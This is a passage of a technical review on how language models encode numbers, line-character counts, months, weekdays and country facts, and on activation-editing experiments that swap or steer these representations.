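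The swap edited 22 of 3,840 dimensions at the last position before the answer, in layer 43 of 48. It succeeded on 83% of typed additions, 86% of typed subtractions, 75% of additions in images and 70% of subtractions in images. The researchers tested it on problems they had not used to find the directions. They tried 16, 22 and 32 dimensions and chose 22 because it was the smallest number that kept at least 90% of the success rate achieved with 32 on all four kinds of problem.

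These directions capture more than the periodic components (the circles) of a helix. Editing only the 11 directions closest to those components produced 84% of the full edit's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 23% in Gemma. Editing the other 11 in Gemma produced about 7%, so most of the effect appeared only when both halves were changed together. A researcher who edited just the periodic part in Gemma could easily have concluded that its numbers are hard to edit.

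The researchers also divided the 22 dimensions into groups of nine and 13. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, and the nine dimensions affect its scores for the next digit. The other 13 are perpendicular to every direction in the unembedding that distinguishes one digit from another. Copying only these 13 gave the complete new answer in just 3–6% of trials.

The 13 dimensions hold the rest of the number. In a problem whose answer was 31, for example, the researchers replaced the nine dimensions with those from a problem whose answer was 52, and the 13 with those from a problem whose answer was 57. The model wrote 57 in 69% of such trials, but in only 9% when the 13 came from an unrelated number. The logit lens can't detect the 13 dimensions directly, because it relies on the unembedding rows. The J-lens also includes effects on later tokens, so it might detect some of what the 13 dimensions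 hold.

An edit found on one kind of problem worked only partly on another. On a scale where the effect of random directions counts as 0% and that of directions found on the target problem counts as 100%, directions from the other operation reached 77% when both problems were typed or both were images. Directions from the same operation reached 53% when one problem was typed and the other was an image. Rotating and rescaling the changes between numbers raised this to 91%. This supports Hu and colleagues' finding, made without editing, that tasks can share an arrangement of numbers but place it along different directions.

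### A count that bends through six dimensions

A model can also use numbers outside arithmetic problems. In text with a fixed line width, it has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model needs the number of characters so far on the line, the line width and the length of the next word, and the text doesn't state any of them.

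After layer 1, a linear probe predicted the character count well enough to account for 98.5% of its variation. However, when the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

One reason for the extra dimensions is that they help the model tell nearby counts apart. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and the model rescales its activations before using them, which would squeeze the larger counts together. A curve that bends back and forth can keep neighbouring counts apart without making any activation much longer than the others.

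The curve also lets the model compare two counts by rotation. An attention head takes the dot product of a vector from the current position with vectors from earlier positions, and draws most on the positions where the product is largest. In Haiku, the activations at earlier line breaks encode the line width, and some heads compare it with the current character count. These heads rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

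In a simplified example, the count and the width are both on a circle with 2° per character, and a head rotates the count by a further 8°. A count of 46 then has the same angle as a width of 50, so the dot product peaks at 1 when four characters are left. At a count of 20, the angles differ by 52° and the product is only 0.62. The same rotation also aligns a count of 96 with a width of 100. If the numbers were on a straight line, the product would be the count times the width, which would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

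The model needs more than one attention head to represent how many characters remain on a line. One head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads with different rotations distinguish the two. The heads' outputs add up to a curve for the number of characters remaining, with 92% of its variation in two dimensions. Near the end of the model, the representations of this number and of the next word's length are almost perpendicular, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

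The researchers tested the six-dimensional code on a passage in which the current line had 42 characters, the limit was 50 and the next word was "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for the original character count and added the average for a different count, at the last two tokens and in three neighbouring early layers. This edit changed whether the model broke the line, even when it was restricted to the six dimensions. A similar edit to the two-dimensional code for the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

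In a broader test, erasing the count's subspace made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. Erasing random subspaces of the same size served as the control. The edits to specific counts are less conclusive because the researchers showed them on only one passage.

In Anthropic's later J-lens experiment, swapping line counts did not move the line breaks. So a J-lens swap can fail on a kind of number that another edit can change. This may be partly because the successful edit was made in early layers, where J-lens lists are mostly unreadable.

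### The character count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same curve in models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Best layer | Variation in count that a linear probe predicted | Variation of the average activations in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 87% | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 85% | 95% |
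| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 79% | 97% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 72% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 49% | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 36% | 79% |

Three dimensions were nearly enough in every model except GPT-2, compared with six in Haiku. Size doesn't explain which models can do the task. Pythia-410m predicted 64% of line breaks correctly, while the larger GPT-2-XL predicted 20%, perhaps because its training data included less text of this kind.

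T-Tech didn't edit any activations, so its results show that the curve exists in other models but not that those models use it. Its design also can't distinguish the character count from the characters remaining, which Haiku represents separately. All the lines had the same width, so the characters remaining were always about 150 minus the count, and a probe for one would work equally well for the other.

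### Counts in small networks

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks, most of them recurrent, on a task with no number symbols. Each network received between 1 and 20 tokens, followed by a signal, and then had to produce the same number of response tokens and stop.

Grant and colleagues used distributed alignment search to swap the count between two sequences. An edit succeeded only if the network then produced exactly the right number of tokens and stopped. They tried two subspace sizes for each network, 16 dimensions and half the vector's width, and kept the better result. The swap worked well in many of the recurrent networks, and these networks behaved as if they had a single counter that went up before the signal and down after it.

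The choice of directions mattered more than how many were swapped. In a recurrent network with 20 neurons, two neurons visibly tracked the count, but swapping both of them worked in only 40% of trials. In another network of the same size and type, swapping a single learned direction that combined many neurons worked in 83% of trials.

In one version of the task, the tokens to count and the response tokens were identical, and swaps mostly failed when the directions for different variables had to be perpendicular. Letting those directions overlap raised the success rate to over 95%. This flexibility makes the result harder to interpret, because an alignment with two counters instead of one worked equally well on the same networks.

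Swaps failed more often for large counts and for counts that were far apart. Small counts came up more often in training, both for the networks and for the procedure that found the directions. If the same is true of Claude, small number words like "five" should be among the easiest to swap.

Small transformers gave a different result. Grant and colleagues conclude that their transformers usually recount the earlier tokens at every step instead of storing a running count. Changing the latest activation then has no lasting effect, because the model doesn't use it at the next step. Recounting is less likely to explain the failures in Anthropic's main experiment, which edited every token position.

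### Numbers that come from comparing tokens

Some numbers depend on several tokens together. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, used prompts such as one in which a conference runs from January 13 to March 13 and the model has to say when an equal period starting on May 13 would end. To answer July, the model has to work out the two-month gap and add it to May.

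The researchers ran every combination of three months and divided the last token's activation into parts. They averaged over the other months to find what the first month contributes by itself, and did the same for the second. What remains after subtracting these contributions depends on the months jointly. For example, an entry might be 1 when the second month is two months after the first, and 0 otherwise. Its average is the same for every first month and every second month, so it belongs entirely to the joint part.

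In Llama-3.1-8B, the joint part for the first two months was arranged by the gap between them. At layers 15 to 17, removing this part sharply reduced accuracy, and keeping only this part and the overall average preserved performance. From layer 18 on, the same was true of a joint part for all three months, which was arranged by the answer.

The researchers then edited the gap. They took the average joint vector for each gap, subtracted the one for the current gap and added the one for a larger gap. This moved the model's answer towards the correspondingly later month, with the greatest effect at layers 15 to 17. Replacing the joint part with one from questions about hours also preserved performance on months, so the model seems to encode the gap in a similar way for both. (Whether models treat months as numbers more generally is a question for the next section.)

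The other pairs of months, such as the second and third, also had joint parts arranged by the gap between the two months, but removing these parts made almost no difference. A researcher who looked only at the geometry could have edited one of these parts and concluded that the model's numbers can't be changed.

### How many dimensions does an edit need?

Successful edits have used between one and 22 dimensions, depending on the number and the model.

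| Number edited | Range | Model | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a sum or subtraction | 0–99 | Gemma4-12B-it | 22 |
| Operand in a sum | 0–99 | GPT-J | 9 (8 in effect) |
| Characters in the line | 1–150 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6 |
| Characters remaining | under 40 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 |
| Running count | 1–20 | Small recurrent network | 1 |

These sizes worked, but they are not minimums. Juan and colleagues tried only three sizes, and 16 dimensions also worked, though less reliably. The evidence for the two edits on Haiku comes from one passage, and the single-dimension result comes from a network that only counted.

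A swap along one line can also work without contradicting the table. Changing one number into another always moves the activation along a single vector, however many dimensions the code has. The extra dimensions are necessary because different changes need different vectors, as with weekdays on a circle. On a circle with period 10, for example, the vector that turns 3 into 5 doesn't turn 5 into 7.

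Anthropic's main experiment used only four number words. Within one prompt template and at one layer, the differences between the activations for these four words span at most three dimensions, even if the full code for numbers has 22. A J-lens swap moves the activation along the difference between two vectors, so in principle it could turn one of these words into another if that difference points in nearly the right direction and the step is long enough.

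## Do models place months and weekdays on a circle, and do they use it?

Months have an order, as numbers do, but the order starts again after December. In several language models, the activations for months and weekdays lie in calendar order around a circle, a pattern that Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace to how often the words occur together in text. The best evidence so far suggests that Llama adds six months by turning the starting month into an ordinary number, adding six, and turning the total back into a month, rather than by moving halfway around the circle. Editing a month's position on the circle can still change the answer, because the edit takes effect before the addition.

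### How sparse autoencoders revealed the circles

Engels and colleagues found the circles with sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalises them for using many vectors at once. Researchers usually hope that each dictionary vector will represent one concept.

Such a dictionary tends to represent a circle with many vectors that point in different directions around it. Two perpendicular vectors would be enough to rebuild any point on the circle, but almost every point would need both. With many vectors, each activation needs only the ones nearest to it, which lowers the penalty. Neighbouring vectors then have a high cosine similarity, so the researchers sorted the dictionary vectors into groups by similarity, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the shapes.

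Researchers sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from GPT-2 small into 1,000 groups and looked through roughly half of them. Three groups gave circles: one of weekdays, one of months, and one of years in the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they looked through about 2,000 groups and again found circles of weekdays and months, but no other clear circles. Circles may be rare, or this method may miss most of them.

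They also made a numerical version of their test for features that can't be split into simpler parts. To check for independent parts, they rotated each two-dimensional plot through 1,000 angles, calculated how much one coordinate reveals about the other at each angle, and kept the lowest value. To check for parts that never occur together, they looked for the narrow strip across the plot that contained the most points, because many points will lie in such a strip if one part is zero whenever the other is present. Both checks rate a ring as hard to split.

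On a score that combined the two checks, the weekday group ranked 9th out of 1,000, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining them another way kept weekdays and years near the top but put months at 105th, so the test supports the weekday circle more firmly than the month circle. In GPT-2, the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which the researchers describe as intensity, so the shape is closer to a cone than a ring.

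### Moving Monday to another point on the circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has both circles but got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so having the circles is evidently not enough for calendar arithmetic.

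The researchers then edited the activation at the weekday or month. They reduced the activations to five principal components and fitted a circle with period 7 for weekdays or 12 for months. To change Monday into Thursday, they calculated Thursday's position on the circle and wrote those coordinates into the activation, without copying anything from a prompt about Thursday. They replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, so that later layers couldn't recover Monday from it.

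They made 294 such edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months in each model. They measured the average gap between the scores of the old and new answers, but did not report how often the model gave the new answer. In early layers, the edit had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new weekday scored 2.58 points higher than the old one on average, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1 between the two. The plane that the sparse autoencoder had found worked nearly as well there, with a lead of 2.01. It also transferred better to other layers. At layer 6, its lead was 2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had no effect.

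The researchers also tried positions inside and outside the circle. Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

These experiments are good evidence that the two coordinates contain enough information about the day for the model to work out an answer. They don't show how the model adds. The edits stopped working after about layers 15 to 17, when attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt, where the addition happens.

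Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, reached a similar conclusion with a cruder edit, adding noise to the subspaces in which dates and times form curves. In an earlier version of the paper, *Shape Happens*, this cut accuracy from 81% to 45%, while noise in random subspaces changed it by at most half a percentage point. The result shows that the models need these subspaces, but it doesn't show that they need the curves, because noise destroys the information in a subspace whatever its shape.

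### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B adds by rotating the circle, for example when asked which month comes six months after August.

On a circle of months, neighboring months are 30° apart. August is at 240°, and adding six months, or 180°, gives 420°. That is the same position as 60°, so the calculation reaches February without using the number 14 (8 + 6).

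The alternative is to treat August as 8 and add 6 in base 10. On a circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 8 is at 288° and 6 is at 216°. They add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position for a last digit of 4. On a circle with period 20, the same sum is at 252°, the position for 14. A later step then has to turn 14 into February. Most of these periods also occur in the number helix.

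Both methods give February, so Feucht and colleagues had to look inside the model. They first used distributed alignment search, which finds directions by optimising a swap, to locate the addition. For example, they copied the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", leaving the "two" in place. If the edit changes only the month, the model should answer December.

Just before the multilayer perceptron in layer 18, editing eight dimensions at the last token successfully swapped the input month in 93.4% of cases and the number of months in 97.5%. Just after the perceptron, the success rate for the input month was about 80 percentage points lower, but the researchers could now swap the answer in 85.2% of cases. The model therefore seems to combine the month and the number in that perceptron. The same layer combined the inputs for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

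If the model were rotating a circle of months, that circle should be present at the last token in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at the month's own token throughout the model, but they found no reliable circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

The most direct evidence comes from copying activations between sums and month questions. When the researchers copied the answer's subspace from "6+8=" into a month question at layer 18, the model answered February. Across the sums they tried, this worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without an edit. Copying in the other direction, from the question about August into an unrelated sum, made the model answer 14. Such edits gave the expected total in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large.

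A month circle can't explain that result, because 2 and 14 are the same point on it. The edited sums also gave different answers for totals of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. Even when Llama got a month question wrong, copying its activation from that question into a sum gave the right total 63% of the time. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, the model could compute 30 but fail to convert it to June.

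### Which errors the circle would not predict

A model that adds months by moving around a circle should handle "four months after January" and "four months after November" equally well. Llama got every month question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% when it fell in a later one. Larger numbers explain some of that gap, since the questions went up to twenty-four months. But the published percentages imply that even when the number of months was twelve or less, Llama got only 52 of the 78 questions with later-year answers right, or 67%.

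This pattern is weaker evidence than the copied activations. When Engels and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 144 month questions, 78 of which ran past December, it got 143 right. They used a slightly older model and different wording, and they compared only the scores of the month names. Difficulty with questions that run past December may therefore depend on the prompt or the scoring.

Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86%. The neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and 16 of them contribute strongly to the answers to month questions. Two of the neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Switching off just those two moved some of the probability from the right month to the months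 next to it, as expected if the model loses the odd-or-even signal.

This helps explain why a component taken from questions about hours also worked on months, which the experiments on gaps between months left open. Llama seems to convert hours and months into the same kind of number.

The results are less clear for weekdays. The copying experiments made most sense if Monday counted as 5, but a later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers suggest that weekdays have no agreed numbering, and they say they don't understand the one Llama uses. The evidence for the periodic code is also incomplete. When the researchers edited only the periodic coordinates, they had to use ten times the natural strength, so later layers probably also use something else. They studied only one model and only questions that count forward, and they did not work out how the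 model turns 14 into February.

The circle still encodes the input month at the word "August", and a circle appears again for the answer in later layers. The edits by Engels and colleagues worked because they changed the month before the model turned it into a number. Their measurements are still valid, but, at least for Llama, they don't imply that the model adds by moving around the circle.

### Following the curve instead of cutting across it

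*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studies the late circle of answers. The researchers gradually moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B from one answer to another and watched how the model's output changed along the way. They tested weekdays, months, letters of the alphabet and ages. A typical age question gives Alice's age, states how much older Bob is, and asks for Bob's age.

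To build a curve for weekdays, they recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They reduced it to 64 principal components and averaged over all questions with the same correct answer, which gave seven points. They then fitted a smooth closed curve through the points. They also fitted a closed curve for months, but used open curves for letters and ages.

Let h₀ and h₁ be the average activations for the starting and final answers, u₀ and u₁ their positions measured along the curve, and s the function that turns a position into an activation. The two paths, with t running from 0 to 1, are:

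straight: h(t) = (1 − t) h₀ + t h₁

curved: h(t) = s( (1 − t) u₀ + t u₁ )

The straight and curved paths start and end at the same averages but can be far apart in between. On an ideal circle of weekdays with radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, while the curved path stays at radius 1 as it passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

The researchers divided each path into 50 steps and ran the model at each one. Probability moved steadily from each value to the next along the curved path, but tended to jump between values that aren't neighbours along the straight one. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary from Goodfire, the company where most of the team works, shows a straight path on which the model starts to predict words that aren't weekdays.

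To put numbers on this, the researchers compared the outputs with those of the unedited model. Without any edit, the probabilities also form a loop, because when the answer is Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday. For two sets of probabilities p and q, they used the distance

−ln Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table gives the total distance from the normal outputs along each path. It also gives the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the curve of normal outputs.

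| Concept | Distance from normal outputs, curved path | Distance, straight path | Correlation, curved distances | Correlation, straight distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The straight path strayed between 2.6 and 3.0 times as far as the curved one. The researchers also chose a smooth sequence of outputs and used an optimiser to find activations that would produce it. The optimiser started from a straight line but ended closer to the fitted curve. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the curve, its paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored between 0.23 and 0.42.

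The comparison between the two paths isn't quite fair, because the curved edit changed only the 64 fitted components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while the straight edit replaced the whole activation. Some of the straight edit's odd outputs may therefore come from lost information about the prompt rather than from the shape of the path. The backwards experiment doesn't depend on this difference, so it is stronger evidence that the curve matters.

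All of these edits also acted on the answer just before the model gave it. Swapping "August" in a question would instead edit a quantity the model still has to use, a kind of edit that Wurgaft and colleagues say remains to be tested.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A curve fitted to the seven weekday points fills the gaps between them even if the model doesn't use those gaps. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that Mistral does use them. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" was slightly closer to Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly closer to Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time.

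Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, looked for other meanings that might fill the gaps, such as uncertainty between two days. They wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and varied the balance in five steps from always one day to always the other. Combining these steps with every pair of weekdays, both orders and 32 endings gave 6,720 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 28 and measured its angle and its distance from the centre, scaled so that the fitted ring was at a distance of 1.

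When the prompt was evenly split between days two apart, such as Monday and Wednesday, the activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days. Their average distance from the centre was 0.43, down from 0.56 when the prompt made the day certain. If the split had moved the activations along the ring, they would have pointed to Tuesday and stayed 0.56 from the centre. If the model had averaged the two days, they would also have pointed to Tuesday, but the distance would have fallen to about 0.35, by the geometry of a regular heptagon. When the prompt favoured one day, most activations (76–95%) lay in that day's direction.

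Averaging over prompts could have hidden this. If half the activations point to Monday and half to Wednesday, their average points to Tuesday even though no single activation does. The researchers therefore analysed the two clusters separately. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days such as Monday and Tuesday, the clusters were too close to separate cleanly.

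Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate weekday states that happen to be arranged in a circle. Each state extends along a spoke from the centre, and the distance along the spoke reflects how strongly the text indicates that day. This fits the earlier GPT-2 finding that distance from the centre varied with intensity.

### Steps in early layers, smooth changes in late ones

The researchers also moved the weekday's activation around the ring in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," editing it in layer 2 and measuring the effect near the end of the model. Small movements had little effect near a weekday and a larger effect between weekdays. The response was 3.7 times as strong between weekdays as at them in Llama and 6.7 times as strong in Mistral, but only 1.3 times as strong in GPT-2 XL. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary text tend to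 lie where small edits have little effect, so this suggests that the points between weekdays are unlike the activations the model normally produces.

When Gupta and colleagues made the same kind of edit in layer 28, the output changed smoothly, as it had for Wurgaft and colleagues, so the two results are compatible. After an early edit, the activation passes through many more layers, which can push an in-between activation towards one day or another. After a late edit, only a few layers remain before the model turns the activation into probabilities, so smooth output is weak evidence that the model represents anything between the days.

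The gaps between days on the ring do not represent time of day either. Naming an hour shifted the weekday activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, and unrelated phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. A second test used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large edit along an off-ring direction, derived from early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. The weekday activation does encode the time of day, but almost entirely in directions off the ring.

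In ordinary web text, the activations for the seven weekdays form distinct clusters on the ring once a shift caused by the earlier text is removed. Before that, the activations for each day seemed to spread into the gaps between days. The researchers took about 33,000 excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced the last word with each of the other six. They found that the earlier text shifts all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift reduced the spread around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

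The search couldn't have shown whether words like "weekend" occupy the gaps between days, because the web excerpts always ended in the name of a day. Such words were promising candidates, since Engels and colleagues had seen "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral, and "winter" between December and January. Gupta and colleagues also tested only weekdays, which are discrete in ordinary use, and they caution that low sensitivity may not always identify natural activations. The evidence against a continuous weekday ring is fairly strong, but nobody has run the equivalent tests on months.

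### Exchanging a month and moving towards it

The accounts differ much more in their predictions for moving gradually from August to November than for replacing August with November outright. The predictions below follow from each account, and those for the spokes account assume that months behave like weekdays.

| Account | Exchanging August for November | Moving gradually from August to November |
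|---|---|---|
| The model turns a month circle | Works if the edit sets the new angle | The answer passes smoothly through the months between |
| The model adds in base 10 | Works at the word "August" in early layers, but later the edit has to change 8 to 11 | Depends on the layer, and a mixture of the codes for 8 and 11 need not mean 9 or 10 |
| The answers lie on a curve | A straight edit and a curved one end at the same place | Only the curved path passes through September and October |
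| The months are separate spokes | Works if the edit gets close enough to November's spoke | In early layers the answer changes in steps, and in late layers smoothly |

A complete exchange should be possible under all of these accounts, and the measured success rates support this:

| What the researchers changed | Where in Llama-3.1-8B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday in the question, moved along the ring | At the weekday, up to layer 14 | About 70% |
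| Weekday in the question, eight learned dimensions | Last token, before the layer 18 perceptron | 98.7% |
| Month in the question, eight learned dimensions | Last token, before the layer 18 perceptron | 93.4% |
| Weekday in the answer, moved along the ring | Last token, layer 31 | 83% |

The first and last rows come from Gupta and colleagues, and the other two come from Feucht and colleagues, who tested only questions the model had answered correctly. The edit at the weekday itself stopped working altogether by layer 22, after the model had copied the day elsewhere.

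So the circle alone doesn't explain why J-lens swaps worked only partially for months in Anthropic's experiment. A swap only has to end at the right month, whatever the shape of the path between the two. The conversion of months to numbers could matter more. The J-lens vector for "August" reflects what makes a model output "August", so once the model has converted August to 8, swapping that vector may not change the representation the model is using. This would apply only to questions that involve counting, and only if Claude handles months as Llama does.

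The spokes suggest a different reason. The months may be separate states, in which case an edit that falls short should leave the old answer in place instead of giving an intermediate one. Failed swaps on Claude usually did leave the original answer on top, but this also happened in other categories.

If the months lie on a circle, a double-strength swap should often land closer to the month just past the target than to the target itself. For example, if the circle is ideal and the J-lens vectors match the months exactly, a normal swap from January to February moves 30° round the circle and lands on February. A double-strength swap adds the same step again and lands outside the circle at about 54°, which is closer to March. The same overshoot happens for any two months up to four apart, but for months five or six apart the target remains the nearest. On Ouro, doubling the strength stopped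 all the successful month swaps from working, but it also ruined most of the animal swaps, and animals have no such order. A better test would check whether failed double-strength swaps tend to give the answer for the month just past the target.

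## How are countries encoded, and why do facts about them follow a swap?

A model's representation of a country has to give it access to many facts, such as the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and most of these can't be worked out from one another. Yet in Claude, a single edit from France to China changed the answers to several questions about these facts together.

A model could organise facts about a country in two ways. In a look-up design, the activation at "France" holds one vector that identifies the country, and later layers use it to produce the fact the prompt requires. In a stored-facts design, the activation already contains the capital, the language and the continent, each in its own subspace, and later layers only select the right one.

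Of 48 country swaps on Claude, 42 succeeded, but we can't tell from this which design the model uses, because one swap could redirect every fact under either. In a look-up design, the swap changes the identity that all the later steps depend on. In a stored-facts design, it works if the J-lens vector for "France" is itself a blend of the stored facts. For example, suppose the capital, language and continent took one coordinate each, with France at (1, 1, 1) and China at (−1, −1, −1). Moving from one to the other would change all three facts.

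If the facts about a country have separate coordinates, a researcher could make a more selective edit that changes only the capital. The model would then represent France as a country whose capital is Beijing but whose people still speak French.

### Changing one fact and keeping the rest

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this kind of edit. Its subjects include 3,552 cities but no countries. A city's country is one of the facts it tests, along with language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

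In a typical test, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", and the researchers copy part of Tokyo's activation into the activation for Paris. If that part holds the continent, the model should answer "Asia". Given "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French" after the same edit. The Cause score is the share of edits that change the targeted fact as intended. The Iso (isolation) score is the share of tests in which the other facts stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

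An edit that did nothing would score about 50% by this definition, because it would always preserve everything else without ever changing the target. The table gives the overall scores of four methods on Llama-2-7B, averaged over cities and four other kinds of subject, including verbs and occupations.

| Method | Score on new subjects | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
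| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The multi-task version is trained to find directions that change the target fact when swapped, with a penalty for changing the other facts. It reached high scores while editing about 160 of 4,096 dimensions, but those scores are still closer to the score for making no edit than to 100%.

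For facts about cities, the multi-task method could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model. Country and language may be linked because later layers work out the language from the country. In that case, editing the country would change the language too, whichever directions the edit used. The same would happen if the model stored the two facts in overlapping subspaces.

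Edits to a city's country began to work fairly often at layer 8 of 32, and the Iso score rose from 0.5 to 0.8 between layers 8 and 16. So the model seems to encode the facts together in its early layers and more separately towards the middle.

Later work has mostly refined the search for separate facts. *MIB* (2025) reran the tests for country, continent and language and found that methods could generally locate and separate these facts, while replacing the whole activation failed completely. *HyperDAS* (2025) tries to automate the search. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the benchmark to compare sparse autoencoders, for example by testing whether an edit can change Paris's country to Japan but leave its language as French. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies the multi-task method to Llama-3.1-8B to isolate a city's language from five other facts.

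Some edits may fail because the model had no clear answer to begin with, so an edit is unlikely to produce a clear new one. When *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) ranked the possible answers to each prompt by the model's scores, the right continent came first on only 43.8% of continent prompts.

### From a country to its capital in one linear step

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject to a fact about it. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject, such as "England", in a middle layer, and let o be the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. They approximated everything the model does in between with one linear map and a constant:

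o ≈ β W s + b

W is a Jacobian averaged over eight examples of the same relation, such as eight countries and their capitals. The constant b is the same for every subject, and β corrects for W underestimating the size of the changes. The J-lens also averages a Jacobian, but over ordinary text instead of examples of one relation.

They tested 47 relations on GPT-J. For 48% of them, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. For the chief executives of companies, it matched the model less than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name 69 of them. They also ran the formula backwards to change the model's answer from o to o′, by adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the subject's activation (in practice, using an approximate inverse). For the relations they examined closely, this worked about as well as replacing the activation with that of a subject whose answer is o′.

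The formula's success doesn't show whether the capital was already in the activation, because a linear map can also be a look-up table. Suppose France is (1, 0, 0), China is (0, 1, 0) and Greece is (0, 0, 1), so the vectors identify the countries and contain nothing else. A matrix whose columns are the vectors for Paris, Beijing and Athens then turns each country's vector into its capital's.

The formula did much worse when the researchers started from the subject's embedding, before the model's early layers had added anything. Those layers seem to do something that a single linear map can't capture, and the rest of the computation is nearly linear for many relations.

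The added information can still be present when the model gives the wrong answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. Its top answer was the true one only 2% of the time, but the formula, applied at the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer 54% of the time.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether different facts share an identity vector. They split the formula into a term that depends on the country, βWs, and a constant, b. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant from one relation with the country term from another. The table shows how often the right city then ranked first in OLMo-3-7B's vocabulary scores.

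| Country term | Capitals correct, out of 22 | Largest cities correct, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| From the same relation | 12 | 12 |
| From the other relation | 12 | 8 |
| From the neutral prompt "… is known for" | 7 | 4 |
| None, only the constant | 0 | 0 |

The constant for capitals worked just as well with a country term calculated for largest cities. The country term therefore seems to identify the country, while the constant sets the kind of answer. For example, the country term for Australia might raise the scores of both Sydney and Canberra, and the constant might favour capitals. The result supports the idea that both facts use the same representation of the country, though capitals and largest cities are very similar facts. Combining terms for capitals with terms for languages or currencies would be a harder test.

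The two designs may also describe different stages of the same process. Rohweder and colleagues point out that early and middle layers could look up facts about a subject and add them to its activation, and later layers could then select the one needed to answer the prompt. That would fit the *RAVEL* results, in which a city's facts became easier to separate towards the middle of Llama.

### Latitude, longitude or just the country?

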